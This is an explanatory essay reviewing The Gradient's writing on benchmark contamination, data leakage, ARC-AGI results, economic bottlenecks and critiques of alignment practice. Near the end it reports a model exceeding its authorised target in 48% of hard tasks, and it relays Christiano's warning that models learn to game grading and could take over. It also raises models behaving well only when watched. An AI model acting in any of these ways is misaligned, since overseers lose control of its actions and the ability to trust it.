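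Those models were already behind the best when the essay appeared, so the figure is out of date. Two chatbots talking to each other also differ from a chatbot talking to a person, who can repeat an instruction. Li's wider complaint has since been partly addressed. By April 2026, a survey in ICLR Blogposts by Kenneth Marino, Md Farhan Ishmam and Ana Marasović could list many test environments for AI agents that operate computers. These tests take many steps, but completing a task on a website differs from helping a traveller who keeps changing their mind.

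Interactive tests can also make AI look worse than it is. NetHack is a complicated computer game that researchers adapted as a benchmark, and no system has come close to finishing it. In the same collection, Michael Matthews and colleagues found that the benchmark's limits on what a player can see and do make much of the game inaccessible. Scores improved when they changed those limits. Nearly all of The Gradient's essays on evaluation are about results that look too good rather than too bad.

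### Mistakes in ordinary practice

Michael Lones, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, wrote *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* (2024) for people who train their own models. Much of it is about data leakage, where information the model shouldn't have, usually from the test data, gets into its training.

His clearest example is a group of papers on predicting premature birth, many of which reported high accuracy. The researchers had enlarged their datasets with altered copies of existing cases, a common and legitimate technique, but they had done it before setting the test cases aside. As a result, versions of the same case ended up in both the training and test data. When reviewers corrected the order, performance dropped from nearly perfect to not much better than random.

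Leakage can also happen gradually, when a researcher keeps adjusting a model to improve its score and retesting it on the same data. After enough rounds, the test data have influenced the design, even though the model never trained on them. Lones pointed out that a whole field does this when everybody competes on the same benchmark. Researchers also compete over tenths of a percent on some popular image datasets in which a couple of percent of the labels are wrong.

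This resembles Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Michael Fire's *Goodhart's Law* (2019), published in The Gradient, is about publication and citation counts rather than model scores. Fire analysed more than 120 million papers and argued that researchers were writing shorter papers with more co-authors, and citing themselves more, to raise those counts.

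Lones recommended a checklist called REFORMS, which he and 18 other researchers had written, and advised readers to examine what information their models use. These steps should catch many accidental leaks in a project whose data the researcher controls. They are less useful for large language models, because outsiders often can't find out what the developers trained them on. If the test questions are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them.

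### Fresh problems for old tests

Hugh Zhang, the co-founder who had argued for releasing GPT-2, investigated data contamination in his own research. Data contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and his colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems to imitate GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8k on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the problems took and how large the answers were. A model that had really learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both.

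Some models were less accurate on the new problems, by up to 8%, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The strongest models dropped little or not at all. Even inflated scores usually reflected some real ability. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

To find out whether contamination was the cause, the team measured how familiar each model was with the old questions. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen before. The team calculated

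(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token xᵢ after the ones before it, and c is the number of characters in the question. Dividing by c makes questions of different lengths comparable. Models with higher values tended to drop more on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

The exceptions suggest that contamination was only part of the cause. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL's score dropped especially far, though the model showed only weak signs of having been trained on the old questions. The Llemma models showed stronger signs, and their makers had found a few of the questions in the training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and his colleagues suspected that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had picked whichever version of their model scored best on GSM8k. Picking a version this way is the gradual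 leakage that Lones described.

Like Niven and Kao, Zhang's team tested the same skill with changed questions and looked for a fall in the score. That check removed almost all of BERT's advantage over guessing in 2019, but the best models passed it in 2024. The tasks were different, but BERT's result is no longer enough evidence to assume that high scores come from tricks. The strongest models may have passed because their developers kept the old questions out of training, or because they were so good at arithmetic that having seen those questions made no difference. Which explanation is right matters for harder benchmarks, where having seen the answers would raise a model's score more.

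A new test also becomes less useful once its questions are public. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that evaluation still falls short despite enormous effort, because generative AI breaks the assumptions behind traditional benchmarks. As its title indicates, it prefers competitions, which can set new problems each time, much like the rolling benchmarks that Jacobsen and his co-authors wanted in 2020.

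The best defence of benchmarks is their record. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that researchers have advanced machine learning mainly by competing on them, so if that progress is real, benchmarks have in some sense worked. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo reconciles this with the criticism by distinguishing between using a benchmark to guide research and using it to certify that a system is ready for use. An error of a few points on GSM8k would hardly have misled anyone about the direction of progress, but it could easily have led a buyer to choose the worse of two similar models.

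## How have its sceptical essays about AI progress held up?

Four essays in The Gradient predicted that AI would fall short of enthusiasts' expectations. They respectively expressed doubt that neural networks could handle the variety of the visual world, that models trained on text and images could match human intelligence, that AI would soon speed up economic growth, and that AI companies' safety research would prevent a catastrophe. Better models are strong evidence about the claims about ability, but much weaker evidence about growth, because an economy can be slow to adopt capable AI.

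### What models could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November.

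On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The standard setup is probably fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted score is the better guide to what a model can do, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

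Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, was bolder than most at 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

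The magazine had published good reasons to distrust benchmark scores, but leaked answers can't explain how an AI solves an open problem, because no answer has been published. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that OpenAI's AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

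### Too many possible pictures

Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (2019) listed three weaknesses of neural networks that process images. The networks needed a lot of labelled data, could fail on pictures unlike those in their training set, and made mistakes when images were changed in ways that wouldn't fool a person. One network's score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera angle. In a photograph of a monkey in the jungle with a guitar pasted in, another network misidentified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because monkeys seldom carry guitars and birds are common in jungles.

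More data would help with each of these, but Yuille and Liu argued that there could never be enough, because the number of possible scenes is too large. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten kinds of object from 1,000, without counting where they are placed or which ones partly hide others. No training or test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of these combinations. Yuille and Liu thought it highly unlikely that neural networks in their current form could handle this variety.

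They wanted systems that build scenes from reusable parts according to rules and that represent cause and effect. They drew a comparison with astronomy, where Newton's laws explain the planets' motion with very few adjustable numbers, while Ptolemy's older system predicted well but needed a great deal of data to set its details. They made an exception for medical images, which vary much less. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

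A network that handled unfamiliar combinations well would count against them, and they gave an example of a task that requires this. In one kind of IQ test, the solver sees eight pictures in a three-by-three grid and must work out the ninth from hidden rules. Attempts to train neural networks on these puzzles had failed. AI now does very well on the ARC-AGI tests, which also consist of unfamiliar puzzles with hidden rules. In 2026 four teams in the ARC Prize competition passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, and Faisal reports a top score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

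The way GPT-6 Astra solved its puzzles fits the essay better. ARC Prize found that it turned each strange game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is close to the structured causal model that Yuille and Liu had asked for. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he complained that little was known about how the system works. Yuille and Liu were right about what a good solution would look like, but probably wrong that networks would need much help to find one, unless OpenAI has added a separate component that it hasn't described.

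ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle the original question about photographs, because its games are simple and two-dimensional. A model could win all of them and still fail to recognise a half-hidden sofa in a photograph. The essay's advice on testing also remains sound. Yuille and Liu wanted researchers to test for the worst cases as well as the average, since datasets for driverless cars almost never include a baby sitting in the road.

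### Intelligence without a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many researchers hope to reach it with multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and actions. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that this strategy was "sure to fail in the near term". He wrote that a true AGI must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.

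Spiegel first disputed that language models understand the world. The best evidence that they might understand it came from a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal state, which suggested that it contained a representation of the board. Spiegel replied that Othello is a game of symbols that anyone can play with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. The network had also learned some rules of thumb that don't hold in every game.

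He suspected that language models rely on a huge number of such rules. A person knows that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because fridges are bigger than apples, but a model could reject the sentence based on how people use the two words, without any concept of size.

He thought adding images and actions would not fix this. Developers usually train separate components for each kind of data and then join them, so what the model knows about an object may not fit together. Text and images are plentiful, but there is far too little data about physical action. Training a model on concepts people already have also doesn't teach it to form new ones, and he thought models became more limited as tasks differed more from their training data.

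Spiegel's point about new concepts has held up worst. GPT-6 Astra worked out games it had never seen, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. But those games, like Othello, involve no physical skill, which is what mattered to Spiegel. His claim about the physical world would be refuted if one system could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and cook a meal, but not by any number of solved puzzles or proofs.

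This also makes the essay less informative than its title suggests. It never says how long the "near term" is, and a model that outperformed people at every desk job would still not be AGI by its definition. Spiegel didn't claim that progress was about to stall, but anyone who read the essay that way in June 2025 was badly misled.

### The three per cent barrier

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) judged AI by its effect on the economy. Ramani wrote about economics for The Economist and Wang was an engineer at Google DeepMind. They observed that output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than 3% a year over the long run, despite steam, electricity and the internet. They would call AI transformative if it pushed growth past that limit and growth kept accelerating.

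Their main argument is about bottlenecks. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. People can't live in essays, so the economy might only double. The arithmetic works if each activity takes half of all labour and people want the two products in fixed proportions. When AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, output grows by a factor of

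1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.5 and k = 100, that is 1.98. Infinitely fast writing would raise it only to 2, and automating 90% of all work at infinite speed would raise it to 10. The ceiling disappears only when AI does all the work. Real economies are more flexible, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but the ceiling explains why Ramani and Wang cared more about the hardest tasks than about the most impressive results.

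They listed many such tasks. Robots lagged far behind chatbots, much expert knowledge has never been written down, and regulation and politics block even old technology. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although machines that could do at least part of their work have existed for decades. Research has bottlenecks too, since somebody must still pipette fluids into test tubes even if an AI can summarise papers instantly.

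The essays were weakest in their technical forecasts. They suggested that current methods might soon reach their limits, quoting an industry analysis that called another tenfold increase in computing power impractical. They also called it "telling" that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, and Todd reports that the main drivers of progress he identified in early 2025, including training on more data with more computing power, have all kept working.

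The economic forecast has held up much better. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, with only 0.3% in manufacturing. Together the figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. Output per hour differs from output per person, and neither figure isolates the effect of AI, but there is no sign of explosive growth. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated the technology, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

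It is less clear that bottlenecks are the reason. By the measure Todd uses, only 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, so the economy may not have had time to adapt. Slow adoption and permanent bottlenecks would produce much the same productivity figures today. Growth should jump as adoption spreads if delay is the problem, but stay modest if the problem is construction, care and regulation.

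Ramani and Wang also cited interest rates as evidence. If investors expected AI to bring vast wealth or catastrophe, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. Rates were low in 2023. But interest rates reflect what investors expect, and recent experience gives little reason to trust even excellent forecasters' expectations about AI.

The rapid progress in mathematics fits their theory quite well, since proofs require no physical experiments. AI research also has few physical steps, which strengthens the most common objection they heard, that AI could automate AI research and then remove the remaining obstacles. They answered that the same obstacles would also hinder automating AI research. That answer was more persuasive in 2023, before models became so good at mathematics and code, though experiments and building permits would still delay the gains from better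 software.

### Safety research as product development

Jessica Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) looked at what companies actually did in the name of alignment. The companies began with a model that could answer questions but might be offensive. The model wrote two answers, and a person (for OpenAI's ChatGPT) or another AI (for Anthropic's Claude) chose the more helpful, harmless and honest one. The company used many such choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then used those predictions to improve the first model's answers.

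Dai compared this to a focus group, a good way to make a product that people would buy, and found it "a bit too coincidental" that the leading alignment methods suited that purpose so well. She thought they produced a chatbot that sounded good but wasn't necessarily good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious "Mei". Training had removed the slurs but not the stereotype. Dai didn't accuse the researchers of bad faith or want them to stop.

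Dai also criticised "critihype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. A warning that AI may be powerful enough to kill everyone also advertises it as powerful enough to make important decisions. Yet the catastrophes people describe require somebody to hand over those decisions, or control of money and power grids. Dai thought people debating AI's capabilities overlooked this step, and that companies profited from the omission.

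The commercial incentive is visible in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. The announcement also describes a test of how models act, not just their tone. Given difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers want an assistant that stays within its instructions, so the commercial incentive supports safety here. That incentive is missing for failures customers can't see, because a model that behaved well only when somebody was checking would sell just as easily.

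Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment Dai quoted, used to lead OpenAI's alignment team and helped pioneer training on human feedback. His *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* argues that people shouldn't judge alignment by how companies decide their chatbots should behave. Some of alignment's aims, such as AI that doesn't double down on lies or murder everyone, ought to be uncontroversial. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

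Christiano's concern is surprisingly close to Dai's complaint about chatbots that merely sound good. She took it as evidence that the companies were working on the wrong problem, while he sees it as how the disaster could happen. The charge of critihype doesn't answer him, since a warning can be both good publicity and true, and Dai noted that many people who fear extinction also criticise the companies.

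Slow economic growth doesn't prove him wrong either. Ramani and Wang wrote that an AI capable of threatening humanity would have to overcome the same obstacles as one that transformed the economy. That doesn't follow, because software could do enormous damage without being able to build a house or get permission for one.

Dai's essay first appeared in Reboot, where a reader replied that their main disagreement was over how fast and how far AI would advance. Talk of extinction may only add to the hype if people can easily keep control of AI, but if control is hard, they need to prepare before the crucial moment. Recent progress favours the reader's side, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. People are also handing more tasks to AI, probably because it is useful and not because of frightening headlines, but Dai's point that each handover is a choice still applies.

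### A forecast in the other direction

The magazine didn't hold its writers to a sceptical view. *Software²*, by the Meta researcher Minqi Jiang, appeared in 2023, the same year as Ramani and Wang's essay. Both essays cited projections that good human-written text might run short by the mid-2020s. Ramani and Wang saw this as a possible limit on AI progress, while Jiang expected researchers to build AI that found or made its own training data.

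He proposed searching among programs that generate data, such as simulators, for the ones the current model would learn most from. The search would also need to reward variety and stay close to tasks that people care about. He called one model more general than another if it did at least as well on every task in some domain and better on at least one. An "increasingly general intelligence" would keep surpassing its earlier versions in this way.

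Jiang's example was a virtual assistant that would control a web browser, practising on simulated pages and real sites until it could schedule meetings or order groceries. ChatGPT could not do this at the time. GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, organise a calendar and hunt for apartments, and it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI. Developers now routinely train leading models on synthetic data produced by other models. Jiang therefore predicted both the product and an important part of the method. A system that continually chooses its own lessons, without engineers planning the next version, is still some way off.

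A shortage of training data may yet slow AI progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* discusses a scenario in which AI automates its own research, generates training material for its successors and becomes superhuman within months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that shortages would delay such a takeoff but not stop it. How much a shortage matters depends on the subject. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so AI can produce almost unlimited practice in mathematics and coding, and Marcus suspects that GPT-6 Astra does best in fields where answers can be verified. Nobody has a similar check for running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim, two of the jobs that Ramani and Wang thought AI would struggle to learn.
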